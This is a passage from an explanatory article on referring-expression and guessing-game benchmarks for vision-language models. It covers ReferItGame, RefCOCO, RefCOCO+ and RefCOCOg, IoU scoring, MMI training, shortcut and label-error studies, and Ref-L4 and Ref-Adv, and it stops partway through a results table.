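# Referring expressions and guessing games as tests of visual and conversational reasoning: from ReferIt to GuessWhat?! and Twenty Questions

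## What are referring expressions and guessing games?

A referring expression is a phrase, such as "the small blue mug", meant to pick out exactly one thing in a scene. In a guessing game, one player knows the target and another has to identify it by asking questions. Researchers use both to test AI systems, especially multimodal models, which take both images and text as input. Large-scale work on real photographs began with *ReferItGame* (2014), by Kazemzadeh, Ordonez and colleagues, in which one person describes an object in a photograph and a second person clicks on it. Later tests replaced the description with a dialogue, and some used no picture.

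### One scene, three tests

Suppose eight mugs are on a table. Each is red or blue, large or small, and has its handle on the left or the right. Every combination occurs exactly once.

We could ask "How many mugs are red?" and the answer would be four. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced this task, called visual question answering (VQA), in which a system is given an image and a question about it in ordinary language and must give an accurate answer, also in ordinary language. The question can concern a count, a colour or something in the background, and nobody needs to have a particular mug in mind.

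Suppose somebody wants the small blue mug with its handle on the left. "The blue mug" fits four mugs and "the small blue mug" fits two. Only "the small blue mug with the handle on the left" fits one, and dropping any of its three properties would make it fit two. Finding the object in an image that a referring expression describes is called referring expression comprehension (REC).

The mug to find is the target. The candidate set is everything the target could still be, given what the speaker has said so far, so it shrinks from eight mugs to four, two and then one. The other seven mugs are distractors, meaning candidates of the same category as the target. A hard distractor fits part of the expression but not all of it. Six of the seven are hard distractors, not counting the word "mug", which fits everything on the table. The exception is the large red mug with its handle on the right, which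 shares only its category with the target. Hard distractors make a model more likely to choose wrongly if it misses a detail, but a model that overlooked the handle would still pick the right mug half the time by luck.

In the third test, the model gets no description and has to ask questions to identify the target. It asks whether the mug is red, and the answer "no" leaves four mugs. It asks whether the mug is large, and "no" leaves two. It asks whether the handle is on the left, and "yes" leaves one. The player who asks is the questioner, and the player or program that knows the target and replies is the answerer. Three questions are enough because each splits the remaining mugs in half, so each reply gives one bit, the standard unit of information. A questioner who asked about the mugs one at a time could need seven questions.

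The target varies from game to game. In *GuessWhat?!* (2016), by de Vries, Pietquin and colleagues, it is an object in a photograph that both players can see. In *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Das and colleagues (2017), it is a whole image, which the questioner has to pick from a line-up. Wang and Mahjoubfar (2026), in *AMIGO*, hide one dress in a gallery of six to forty or more that look much like it. Wang and Rambow (2026), in *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, use pictures of dogs, baskets and tangrams (abstract figures made from a few flat pieces), and *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) takes its human baseline from a tangram game with 20 figures on the board. Zhang, Lu and Jaitly (2023), in *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games*, use no pictures. Their target is a celebrity or an everyday thing such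 as a printer, and the model asking the questions never sees a list, so it has to come up with the candidates from its own knowledge.

These papers do not agree on what to call the players:

| Source | Knows the target | Has to find it | What the first player may say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazemzadeh and colleagues | Player 1 | Player 2 | one written phrase |
| *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* | informant | guesser | descriptions, until the guesser succeeds |
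| Wang and Rambow | Director | Matcher | a description, replies to questions, or both |
| de Vries and colleagues | oracle | questioner | yes, no, not applicable |
| Das and colleagues | A-BOT | Q-BOT | an answer in ordinary language |
| Zhang and colleagues | judge | guesser | yes, no, maybe ("dunno" for celebrities) |
| Wang and Mahjoubfar | oracle or user | the model under test | yes, no, unsure, or "skip" for a question that breaks the rules |

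### Producing a phrase and understanding one

A referring expression has a speaker and a listener, and a model can be tested in either role. In referring expression generation, the speaker is given a target and must find words that single it out. In referring expression comprehension (REC), the listener is given the expression and must identify the target.

Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*, studied both generating and understanding referring expressions because they wanted a better test than image captioning. A picture has so many valid captions that it is hard to say which of two is better. Referring expressions are easier to judge, because one is good if somebody who reads it can find the object.

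Their formulation shows how the two tasks are related. Write S for the phrase, R for a region of the image and I for the image. The speaker looks for the S that makes p(S | R, I) largest, and the listener looks for the R that makes p(R | S, I) largest. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(R | S, I) = p(S | R, I) p(R | I) / Σ p(S | R′, I) p(R′ | I)

where the sum runs over all the candidate regions R′. If every region is equally likely beforehand, the listener can simply choose the region for which the speaker would most probably have used that phrase. On the mug table, take a speaker who is equally ready to say "the blue mug" of any blue mug and never says it of a red one. The listener's probability is then 1/4 for each of the four blue mugs. The phrase is true of the target and still useless. Mao and colleagues therefore trained their speaker model to avoid phrases that would suit another region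 in the same image just as well.

They also observed that REC can be rewritten as a VQA question, such as "where in the image is the car in red?", with a box for an answer. But they insisted that the two differ because a speaker chooses words for a listener, whereas VQA work typically ignores what the listener has in mind. This difference matters for the speaker, but it is small for a model acting as the listener, since REC and VQA are both single-shot, meaning the model gets all its input at once and answers once. A guessing game is multi-turn, meaning it runs over several exchanges.

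Generation, unlike comprehension, is also judged on length. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) tested the open model Molmo-7B-D as a speaker with human listeners. It used 15.4 words per phrase on average, and the listeners found the target 75.2% of the time. After training against a simulated listener that predicts where a person would look after each word, the average fell to 4.0 words and success rose to 80.0%. Training against simulated listeners without gaze brought success as high as 86%, but the phrases grew to as many as 24.4 words on average, so ranking by success alone would put the wordiest speakers on top.

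### Reference and deduction

Reference here means matching words to a thing, and deduction means removing the candidates that contradict the answers so far. They differ in how much of the work the model has to do, but they are hard to tell apart logically, because "small", "blue" and "handle on the left" narrow the set of candidates in the same way whether they come in one phrase or in three replies.

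In REC, someone else has already written the expression that identifies the object, while the questioner in a guessing game has to choose what to ask, remember what earlier replies settled, and draw conclusions from negative answers. "No" to "Is it red?" means "blue" only because these mugs come in two colours; with five colours, it would leave four possibilities. Deduction still depends on reference, because a model that cannot tell the large mugs from the small ones will rule out the wrong ones however well it reasons. A lost game therefore does not by itself show which ability failed.

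Wang and Rambow designed an experiment to pull the two apart, under the names "visual matching" and "information seeking and synthesis". They gave models one of four starting points:

- a full human description, with no questions allowed
- the same description, with optional questions
- a single uninformative attribute, so that the model has to ask for the rest
- nothing at all, with replies limited to yes, no or unclear

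Across eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy was lowest with no description, even though the models asked the most questions in that condition. This suggests that asking questions is a separate difficulty from matching. But some of the drop may come from the answers, because a yes or no gives less information than the fuller replies the models could get in the two middle conditions.

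### When a box counts as correct

In most REC tests, the model answers with a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the object. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. In *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions*, Yu and colleagues (2016) counted a prediction as correct if its IoU was larger than 0.5, which is still the usual cutoff.

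Suppose the true box and the predicted box are both 100 by 100 pixels, and the predicted box is 33 pixels too far to the right. The two share a strip 67 pixels wide, with an area of 6,700 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 6,700 = 13,300 pixels. The IoU is 6,700 / 13,300 = 0.504, so the answer counts as correct. If the predicted box were one pixel further to the right, the IoU would be 6,600 / 13,400 = 0.493, and the answer would count as wrong.

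Other errors reach the cutoff sooner. If the box is shifted both sideways and downwards, it passes at 18 pixels each way and fails at 19. A 70-by-70-pixel box entirely inside the true one also fails, with a score of 0.49, even though it marks the right object. Object-detection contests used the same cutoff years earlier, and their organisers deliberately set it low because the hand-drawn "true" boxes are imprecise.

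IoU therefore depends on both choosing the right mug and outlining it well. A box around a different mug across the table scores zero, but a sloppy box around the right mug can also fail. Researchers who care only about the choice can ask for a point instead. Kazemzadeh and colleagues had the second player click on the object, and Wright and Suhr accept any point inside the target's box. Some papers, such as *FORUM* (2026), also report accuracy at several cutoffs, which at least shows how much of a score depends on careful outlining.

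### Where the idea came from

Much of the early work on reference starts from the philosophy of conversation. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that talk is normally cooperative and set out maxims that cooperative speakers follow: give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, say what is true, be relevant, and be clear and brief. To illustrate the first, Grice describes a car repair in which I need four screws and expect you to hand me four, not two or six. Grice was unsure about the ban on saying too much, because doing so might waste time without being uncooperative.

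Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, turned the maxims into something a program could follow. They called a phrase a distinguishing description if every property in it is true of the target and every other object in view lacks at least one of those properties. They counted all the other objects as potential distractors for the properties to rule out, so a cat could be a distractor for a dog.

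Finding the shortest description that identifies the target, which is the obvious reading of "be brief", can take a lot of computation. If the target has 10 known properties and the description needs three of them, a program that tries every single property, then every pair, and so on has to check up to 175 descriptions. With 50 properties and five needed, the number passes two million. No known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

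A quicker method is to repeatedly choose the property that rules out the most remaining objects, but the resulting description can be longer than necessary. In one of their examples, the target is a large red plastic cup among seven cups. The program chooses "plastic" first because it rules out the most cups, but it then needs both "large" and "red" to identify the target, even though "the large red cup" would have been enough.

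Dale and Reiter preferred a simpler method still, the Incremental Algorithm. The program goes through a fixed list of attributes, keeps each one that rules out at least one remaining object, and stops when only the target is left. It never goes back to delete a word. They favoured it partly because it is fast and partly because people seem to do much the same. Shown a white bird, a black cup and a white cup, people generally say "the white bird", though "the bird" is enough. A speaker who starts with colour would say "white" to exclude the black cup, then "bird" to exclude the white one, without going back to remove "white". Eye-tracking experiments fit this account, since speakers begin talking before they have looked at everything. But as Dale and Reiter acknowledged, people may also add the colour to help the listener find the bird faster, in which case the extra word is not a mistake.

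The game format arose separately, from the need for labelled pictures. Von Ahn and Dabbish (2004), in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, presented the ESP game, in which two strangers who cannot communicate see the same image and type words until both have typed the same one. Since the image is all they share, the word they agree on is usually a good label for it. Words from earlier rounds become taboo, which pushes later pairs towards more specific ones. In four months, 13,630 unpaid players produced 1,271,451 labels.

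A later game, Phetch, was closer to a referring-expression task. Society for Science's *Games with a Purpose* describes how one player writes a description of an image and three others race to find that image among a million or more. The program keeps the descriptions that lead to quick results, so the players check one another's work. Kazemzadeh and colleagues cited the ESP game as a model for ReferItGame, in which the second player's click checks each phrase.

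## How did ReferItGame and RefCOCO make reference measurable?

Kazemzadeh and colleagues built ReferItGame so that a listener would check every phrase. The same game produced RefCOCO, the best-known test of referring expression comprehension.

### A round of the game

Player 1 sees a photograph with one object outlined in red and types a phrase for it. In an example from Kazemzadeh and colleagues, the phrase for a rider is "man in red shirt on horse". Player 2 sees the phrase and the same photograph without the outline, and clicks where the object seems to be. If the click lands on the object, both players score points and swap roles for the next picture. If it misses, neither scores and they keep their roles.

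The click determines the score and lets the researchers check whether at least one other person could find the object from the phrase. They kept the phrases from failed rounds but left them out of their statistics. A timer pushed players to write quickly, which was meant to make the phrases more natural. A filter on IP addresses stopped people from playing both sides of a round.

ReferItGame needed two players online at the same time. When someone was alone, the program offered a "canned" game built from 5,000 recorded rounds, five for each of 1,000 objects. In place of Player 1, it showed a recorded phrase. In place of Player 2, it compared the new phrase with the recorded ones for the same object by looking for shared words, then repeated the click that had followed the closest match. If nothing matched, it clicked at random outside the object and the round failed.

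In canned games, the program's word matching is a weaker check than a human click. Suppose a photograph shows two men and one of the recorded phrases is "man on left". If a player types only "man", the program can repeat the successful click because the two phrases share a word, but a person would have had to guess which man was meant. Canned games made up only 10,431 of the 130,525 successful rounds (8%), though, so they can't have distorted the collection much.

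Those 130,525 rounds gave one expression each, for 96,654 different objects. Kazemzadeh and colleagues give the number of photographs as 19,894 in their abstract and introduction but 19,984 in their account of the collection, so somebody probably swapped two digits. Mao and colleagues and a later survey, *Referring Expression Comprehension* (2020), both give 19,894, but they may well have copied it from the abstract. No result depends on the difference of 90 photographs.

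Unlike the ESP game, ReferItGame used paid players as well as volunteers. Volunteers from the web produced a little over 4,000 expressions in three weeks. At that rate, the full collection would have taken nearly two years, so the researchers also paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, for every ten correct rounds.

### How hard were the phrases?

Kazemzadeh and colleagues used a parser to count the attributes in each expression, such as colour, size or location, leaving aside the word for the object itself. The parser was right 91% of the time on 4,500 expressions that a person had also analysed. Half of the expressions had no attribute, 41% had one, 9% had two and very few had more.

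The mug in the earlier example needed three details to identify it. If the whole phrase is "sky", a model only has to recognise sky, which is ordinary object recognition with a free choice of words. Even a phrase with one attribute, such as "white door", leaves little room for a hard distractor that matches two details but not a third. A good score on ReferItGame is therefore weak evidence that a model can combine several properties.

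Players used every type of attribute more often when the photograph showed several objects of the same category. For example, they located an object relative to another one ("the car to the right of the man") 12% of the time if it was the only one of its category, 22% if there were two, and 26% if there were more. Someone who writes just "sky" is therefore following Grice's advice to say no more than necessary, not being careless. Mao and colleagues complained that the scenes were easy, since some images had only one object of a given class and many of the labelled regions were background "stuff" rather than things.

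### Three collections on COCO images

The next three datasets used photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of more than 300,000 images in which annotators had outlined every object from 80 categories. This time the researchers chose images with at least two objects of the target's category, so that the category name alone would not usually identify the target.

| | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg |
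|---|---|---|---|
| Expressions | 142,209 | 141,564 | 104,560 |
| Objects | 50,000 | 49,856 | 54,822 |
| Images | 19,994 | 19,992 | 26,711 |
| Average length in words | 3.61 | 3.53 | 8.43 |
| Same-category objects per image | 3.9 | 3.9 | 1.63 |
| Collected in a two-player game | yes | yes | no |
| Location words allowed | yes | no | yes |

Players wrote the expressions in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ through the ReferItGame interface. For RefCOCO+, a list of taboo words stopped them from saying where in the picture the object was. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* explains that the ban was meant to elicit descriptions of appearance, which do not depend on the viewer's position and are more interesting for computer vision.

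Mao and colleagues at Google collected RefCOCOg without a game. One Mechanical Turk worker wrote a description of a highlighted object, and another worker later tried to click on the object described. If the click missed, a new worker wrote a new description, for up to three rounds. Mao and colleagues asked for rich, natural descriptions and set no time limit. They also used only images with two to four objects of the target's category, and only targets whose bounding boxes filled at least 5% of the image.

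Expressions in the three datasets differ in style. In a photograph of three giraffes, the same animal is "giraffe on left" in RefCOCO, "giraffe with lowered head" in RefCOCO+, and "an adult giraffe scratching its back with its horn" in RefCOCOg.

*Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* gives RefCOCOg only 85,474 expressions, for the same number of objects and images as in the table. The table's larger figure is better for the original collection because it comes from the collectors and agrees with their average of 1.91 expressions per object. The table's 1.63 same-category objects per image cannot include the target, because every RefCOCOg image has at least two, so it is presumably the number of distractors. If so, a model that recognised the category and then picked at random would be right about 20% of the time on RefCOCO and about 38% on RefCOCOg, which has longer sentences but fewer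 candidates per image.

Banning location words in RefCOCO+ made the test much harder for the models of the time. Choosing among the true boxes, the best model in *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* found 74.0% of people and 76.6% of other objects on RefCOCO, but only 59.2% and 55.6% on RefCOCO+. A model given the coordinates of each box can resolve "giraffe on left" with little information about what the giraffe looks like. The ban may have missed a few location phrases, though. A model trained on RefCOCO+ described one piece of food as "broccoli at 9 o clock", presumably because players had used similar phrases.

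### People and other objects

About half of the targets in RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ are people, so the researchers made two test sets. TestA has images with several people, and testB has images with several objects of some other category. The dataset catalogue for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 750 images in each test set, with 1,975 targets in RefCOCO's testA and 1,810 in its testB. No image appears in both the training and test data.

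The 2016 model did slightly better on RefCOCO's testB than on testA when it was given the true boxes, but its accuracy fell to 67.6% on testA and 55.2% on testB when the boxes came from an object detector. The detector was worse at finding bottles and giraffes than at finding people. A single average over both sets would have hidden the larger drop on testB.

Mao and colleagues originally split RefCOCOg by object, so a model could train on one cat in a photograph and be tested on the other. To check whether this overlap inflated the results, they trained again with whole images kept apart, and accuracy with detected boxes barely changed (44.4% against 44.5% on the validation set). They did not release their test set, and later work often uses a split by image, which has 2,573 validation and 5,023 test objects.

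### From two players to one answer

Kazemzadeh and colleagues had collected the expressions to study how to generate them. They compared the attributes their program chose for an object with those in people's phrases. On randomly chosen objects, 36% of the program's attributes also appeared in people's phrases, and the program included 53% of the attributes people used. But people matched one another only 72% of the time, because "man on right" and "white shirt man" can be equally good names for the same man. Agreement with someone else's wording is therefore a poor measure of whether a phrase works.

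Hu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Natural Language Object Retrieval*, used the same data to test the listener instead. They drew a box around each outlined region, split the photographs evenly between training and testing, and had a model choose a box for each phrase. They scored the answers with the usual IoU cutoff of 0.5. The model chose correctly 72.7% of the time when given all the annotated boxes in the image, but only 17.9% of the time when given 100 boxes from a program that proposes likely objects.

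Much of that gap comes from the candidate boxes rather than from language. Only 59.4% of the phrases had a target that any of the 100 boxes overlapped well enough, so even a model that understood every phrase perfectly could not have scored higher. *Grounding of Textual Phrases in Images by Reconstruction* (2015) later reached 26.9% under the same ceiling.

These scores look less impressive beside a cruder baseline. *Phrase Localization Without Paired Training Examples* (2019) reports that answering with the whole picture every time scores 14.6% on ReferItGame, with a slightly different set of test phrases. The IoU of the whole picture with a target's box is the share of the picture that the box fills. About one target in seven therefore fills at least half of its photograph, and a program can get those right without reading the phrase. Large targets may also explain some odd phrases that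 survived the game, such as "anywhere", which Hu and colleagues found in the data. That instruction would work well if the target covered most of the scene.

The conversion made the test cheap and repeatable, and researchers could compare ten years of models on the same phrases, up to the near-ceiling scores that critics now dispute. It also removed most of what had made ReferItGame a game:

- **The listener's feedback.** In the game, a miss told Player 1 that the phrase had failed, and the player could write differently next time. In the one-way test the phrase is fixed before the model sees it. Even in the game, feedback was a single click and Player 2 could not ask anything, whereas GuessWhat?! later let the questioner ask yes-or-no questions.
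- **The timer.** Players had to be quick. A model can take as long as it likes, and its score does not change.
- **Failure itself.** Every phrase in the standard sets had already led some person to the target. A model never has to notice that a phrase fits two things or none. When Mao and colleagues asked their model for "the woman in white" in a picture without one, it chose a woman in black, because it always returns the region that ranks highest.

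The human and machine scores also measure slightly different things. A person who clicked on the rider's sleeve was marked correct, while a model that drew its box around only the sleeve would be marked wrong.

### Training against the other regions

Mao and colleagues' method brings back the listener as part of training. Their model is a speaker that describes a target region of a picture. An image-recognition network turns the region and the whole picture into 1,000 numbers each, and five more numbers give the region's position and size. A recurrent network uses all of these numbers to produce a phrase word by word. The same model can also act as a listener by picking the region for which a given phrase is most probable.

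The ordinary way to train such a model is to make people's phrases as probable as possible. With S for the phrase, R for the target region, I for the image and θ for the model's adjustable weights, training minimises

J(θ) = −Σ log p(S | R, I, θ)

where the sum runs over all the training examples. Nothing in this formula depends on the other objects in the picture. The model can learn that "girl" is a likely word for a girl and never learn that it is useless when there are two.

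Mao and colleagues therefore replaced the probability of the phrase with the probability that a listener would choose the right region:

J′(θ) = −Σ log [ p(S | R, I, θ) / Σ p(S | R′, I, θ) ]

The inner sum covers the target and the other candidate regions R′. The loss now falls only if the phrase suits the target better than it suits the rest. They called this maximum mutual information (MMI) training. Since it requires running the network on every region, they mostly used a cheaper version that compares the target with one other region at a time:

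J″(θ) = −Σ [ log p(S | R, I, θ) − λ max(0, M − log p(S | R, I, θ) + log p(S | R′, I, θ)) ]

Here M is a margin and λ sets the weight of the comparison. There is no penalty if the phrase's log probability is at least M higher for the target than for R′. Otherwise, the penalty grows with the shortfall.

Take a picture like one of theirs, with two girls, one of whom wears pink. A person has described her as "the girl in pink". Suppose training could move towards either of two versions of the model, with these invented probabilities, natural logarithms, and both M and λ set to 1:

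| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the phrase for the girl in pink | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Probability of the phrase for the other girl | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary loss J | 2.30 | 2.41 |
| Listener loss J′ | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| Margin loss J″ | 3.08 | 2.41 |

A does better under ordinary training because it gives the phrase a slightly higher probability for the right girl. But A has barely learned to use "pink" to tell the girls apart. B does better under both new losses because it would almost never use the phrase for the other girl.

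On RefCOCO's validation phrases, with the true boxes supplied, the change raised accuracy from 65.4% to 67.7% when the comparison region could be any other object, and to 69.9% when it had to be a distractor, an object of the target's own category. On the RefCOCOg test set, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 60.6%. The generated descriptions also improved. For one of two cats, the ordinary model generated "a cat laying on a bed", while the new one generated "a cat laying on the left". But human judges rated only 20.4% of the new model's descriptions as good as a person's or better, up from 15.9%.

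On the RefCOCOg test set, the model found the target from its own phrases 81.1% of the time, but from people's phrases only 60.6% of the time. Its phrases were shorter, which may have helped. But Mao and colleagues pointed out that a model that wrongly calls a dog a cat can still find the dog from that description, so success with its own phrases doesn't show that they are correct.

### Later speakers and listeners

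*Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* kept the MMI objective and added an explicit comparison between the target and nearby objects of the same category. The share of RefCOCO testA images in which two or more objects received the same description fell from 15.6% with the ordinary model to 5.1% with the new one. The experiments also exposed a problem with automatic scores based on word overlap with human phrases. MMI training often lowered these scores, but it usually helped people click on the object described.

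Yu, Tan and colleagues (2016), in *A Joint Speaker-Listener-Reinforcer Model for Referring Expressions*, train separate speaker, listener and reinforcer modules together. The speaker generates phrases and is trained with a margin loss like the one above, plus a penalty if another object's phrase suits the target too well. The listener maps phrases and objects into a shared space, where a phrase should lie close to its own object. The reinforcer is a classifier that scores how well a phrase matches an object, and training shifts the speaker's weights towards phrases that score highly. To find a target, the system raises the listener's similarity score to a power that sets its influence, multiplies it by the speaker's probability, and picks the object with the highest product.

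With true boxes, the combination reached 80.1% on RefCOCO's testA and 81.7% on its testB, and 65.4% and 60.7% on the same splits of RefCOCO+. The listener also helped with writing, by favouring candidate phrases that fitted no other object in the picture. This raised human success on the non-person objects of RefCOCO+ from 53.2% to 58.2%. People still failed on about four in ten, so the ban on location words made phrases hard for machines to write as well as to interpret.

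More recent work trains the speaker on the outcome of the game. *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication* (2024) does this in generated scenes that the speaker and listener see from different positions, so "on the left" may be true for only one of them. Pairs of people succeeded 87.6% of the time, and every model tested, including GPT-4o, did much worse, whether as speaker or as listener.

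A hit or a miss gives only one piece of feedback for a whole phrase, whereas Wright and Suhr's gaze-based training gives feedback for each word. It uses RefCOCO-Gaze, a set of eye-tracking recordings of people listening to RefCOCO phrases. The simulated listener learned from 16,982 of these recordings, and on held-out phrases its predicted gaze ended on the target 84.4% of the time. One of the four reward schemes credits the speaker's decision to stop, but credits words only up to the point where the gaze first reaches the target. For example, if the listener finds the mug at "small blue", later words get no credit.

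Like the original game data, RefCOCO-Gaze includes only people who found the target. The simulated listener was therefore trained without examples of failed searches, and it may find targets from expressions that would confuse a real listener. Wright and Suhr's final scores avoid this problem because they come from human listeners.

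## Do high RefCOCO scores show that models read the whole expression?

Multimodal models now find more than 90% of RefCOCO targets. In *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested CogVLM-Grounding, an open model, which scored 92.4%. In *ReferFlow*, Gao, Fang and colleagues (2026) reported 94.6% for a model with only two billion parameters.

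A model can choose the right object without using every word of the expression. If only one man in a photograph wears a hat, a model can find "the tall man in the hat on the left" from "hat" alone, and it scores the same as one that also checked his height and position. To find out how common such shortcuts are, researchers have removed or altered part of the input and measured how far accuracy falls.

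### Choosing without the expression

In *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018) trained and tested Compositional Modular Networks (CMN), one of the best systems of the time, on RefCOCOg pictures with the true boxes but no expressions. CMN still chose the target 41.1% of the time, compared with 20.4% for random choice and 70.5% for CMN with the expressions. Without the expressions, the target was among CMN's top two choices 73.1% of the time.

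CMN had probably learned Mao and colleagues' rule that a target must share its photograph with others of its category. In a picture with two suitcases, a backpack and a bench, the target then has to be a suitcase. Some categories rarely appear more than once in a photograph, and objects from 43 of COCO's categories were targets less than 1% of the time they appeared. Guessing within the right category would score about 38%, so this shortcut would account for most of the 41.1%.

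Cirik and colleagues also built a two-step system from simple networks. One network discarded unlikely targets without using the expression, and the other used it only to identify the target's category. The target was among the system's top two choices 84.2% of the time. This result is less alarming than it sounds because most RefCOCOg targets have only one or two distractors, so two guesses within the right category will usually include the target. The system scored 48.8% on its first choice, which is what the standard test counts. CMN scored almost 22 points higher, presumably by using words that did more than name the category.

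### Scrambling the words

Word order should matter in a phrase like "the blue bike behind the red car", since the same words can be rearranged to describe the car. Cirik and colleagues retrained CMN on expressions with their words in random order. Its accuracy fell only from 70.5% to 67.5%. It scored 68.7% when given only the nouns and adjectives, although its designers built it to handle relations between objects, which English usually expresses with verbs and prepositions. It scored 64.2% with nouns alone and 58.5% with adjectives alone.

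Cirik and colleagues concluded that such systems don't depend strongly on sentence structure. But they had retrained CMN for each condition, so it could learn to do without the missing information. Their result shows that a system can do well on RefCOCOg without word order, but not whether the ordinary CMN ignored word order. They could have tested that by scrambling the words only after training.

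Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020), in *Words aren't enough, their order matters*, gave the scrambled expressions to people. Five Mechanical Turk workers chose a box for each RefCOCOg test item, and the item counted as solved if at least three chose correctly. The workers solved 8,034 items (83.7%), which Akula and colleagues called Ref-Easy. They called the other 1,568 Ref-Hard.

People can often unscramble words, especially when they can see the picture, so some Ref-Easy expressions may still depend on their structure. Still, the result shows that most RefCOCOg items can't test whether a model uses word order.

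To get items that could, Akula and colleagues asked workers to rewrite the Ref-Hard expressions so that they kept most of their words but picked out a different object. "The blue bike behind the red car" became "The red car behind the blue bike". Three other workers then tried to find the new target, and an expression stayed in the set if at least two succeeded. The resulting 3,704 items form a set named Ref-Adv. In samples of 100 expressions from each set, people found 98% of the Ref-Easy targets, 95% of the Ref-Hard targets and 96% of the Ref-Adv targets. The models did much worse on the two harder sets:

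| Accuracy (%) | RefCOCOg test | Ref-Easy | Ref-Hard | Ref-Adv (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundNet | 65.8 | 67.1 | 54.5 | 42.9 |
| CMN | 69.4 | 69.6 | 68.6 | 49.5 |
| MattNet | 78.5 | 81.0 | 65.9 | 54.6 |
| ViLBERT | 83.6 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 70.9 |

CMN differed from the other models in doing almost as well on Ref-Hard as on Ref-Easy, then losing 19 points when the target changed. It may have matched words without regard to order. But the rewriting also produced unusual targets, such as a purse on a chair or the crowd around a bus, and CMN had learned from RefCOCOg which kinds of object tend to be targets. Both habits would lower its score here, and the results don't separate their effects.

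ViLBERT was the only one of the four models pretrained on a large collection of images and text, and it scored only about one point lower on Ref-Adv than on Ref-Hard. Training it jointly on referring expressions and questions about how objects in a picture relate raised its Ref-Adv score to 73.9%, still more than 20 points below the human score.

### Errors in the answer key

Besides the shortcuts that make scores too high, the benchmarks contain wrong labels that can lower them. Chen and colleagues checked the validation and test sets by hand for typos, expressions that didn't match their targets, and badly drawn boxes. They found problems in 3,054 of 21,586 RefCOCO items (14%), 5,201 of 21,373 RefCOCO+ items (24%) and 675 of 14,498 RefCOCOg items (5%).

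Models can score above 86% on RefCOCO even though 14% of its items are faulty, because most of the errors do little harm. With the faulty items removed, CogVLM-Grounding's score rose from 92.4% to 94.6%, which implies that it scored about 79% on the faulty items themselves. Chen and colleagues quote a typo from the data, "right teddy bea", that still makes clear the target is a teddy bear.

Cleaning raised scores by 1.6 to 3.1 points across all the retested models and datasets and left the ranking of the models unchanged. But nearly two fifths of CogVLM-Grounding's failures on the original RefCOCO were on faulty items, so a model that gains another point or two there may simply have become better at matching incorrect labels.

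### Why longer expressions didn't solve the problem

RefCOCO expressions are very short, and the obvious remedy is to write longer ones. Chen and colleagues did this in Ref-L4, which has 45,341 expressions averaging 24.2 words, for 18,653 objects in 365 categories. They took the objects from the cleaned RefCOCO sets and from Objects365, a larger object-detection collection. They circled each object in red and had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, describe it. People corrected the descriptions, and GPT-4 then rephrased them to add variety.

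CogVLM-Grounding scored highest of the 24 models tested, at 81.7%. It scored 75.1% on small objects and 86.4% on medium-sized ones, so some of the difficulty came from the pictures. By October 2026, Gao and colleagues had reported 94.3% on Ref-L4 for their own model, almost the same as its RefCOCO score.

Long descriptions often contain more clues than a model needs. One in Ref-L4 describes a pale green eraser with a picture of a bear and the word "ERASER" on it, partly covered in patterned plastic, at the bottom right of a cluttered desk. If there is only one eraser on the desk, a model can find it from the word "eraser" alone.

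Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this a "grounding shortcut" in *Ref-Adv*. They plotted the accuracy of a model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, on the RefCOCO sets and found that some longer expressions were easier than shorter ones. They argue that a better test needs expressions with no unnecessary clues, in pictures where something else fits part of the expression.

### How Ref-Adv was built

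Dong and colleagues' benchmark has the same name as Akula and colleagues' set, but it is a separate collection with new expressions. From here on, "Ref-Adv" means the 2026 benchmark. It has 5,000 targets in 2,833 photographs from COCO and OpenImages, a large collection released by Google. People wrote about 1,000 of the expressions and GPT-4o wrote the other 4,000, in a process with four steps:

1. The researchers select photographs with at least three objects of one category, so that every target has at least two distractors, and put a number on each of these objects.
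2. GPT-4o picks the two most similar objects, which become the target and its hard distractor. It lists two attributes that separate this pair from the rest and four that separate the two from each other. Two of those four should be noticeable and two hard to notice.
3. GPT-4o writes expressions that each combine one attribute from each list. It can state what is true of the target ("sitting"), rule out what is true of the hard distractor ("not standing"), or do both.
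4. Three people look for the target in the picture without numbers. They then see the correct box and judge whether the expression is right and unambiguous, and whether the picture has a hard distractor. An expression stays only if all three approve.

Dong and colleagues first asked GPT-4o to write a finished expression in one step, but it kept adding redundant details. Even with the longer procedure, only 18.7% of its expressions passed the human check. GPT-4o fees for the 4,000 that passed came to about $149, not counting the annotators' time.

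Suppose there are three mugs: a blue one with its handle on the left, a blue one with its handle on the right, and a red one with its handle on the left. The expression "the blue mug with its handle on the left" needs both details, because "the blue mug" and "the mug with its handle on the left" would each fit two mugs.

### Three checks on the benchmark

Dong and colleagues then tested whether Ref-Adv has fewer shortcuts. They replaced every expression with "the one", scrambled the words, or deleted one descriptor. To delete a descriptor, they had Qwen2.5-72B, a text-only model, list the descriptors in an expression and rewrite it without one of them, chosen at random. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a 2025 model. InternVL-3-14B, the other model they tested this way, showed much the same pattern.

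| Accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-72B (%) | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | Ref-Adv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original expression | 92.7 | 88.9 | 89.9 | 58.3 |
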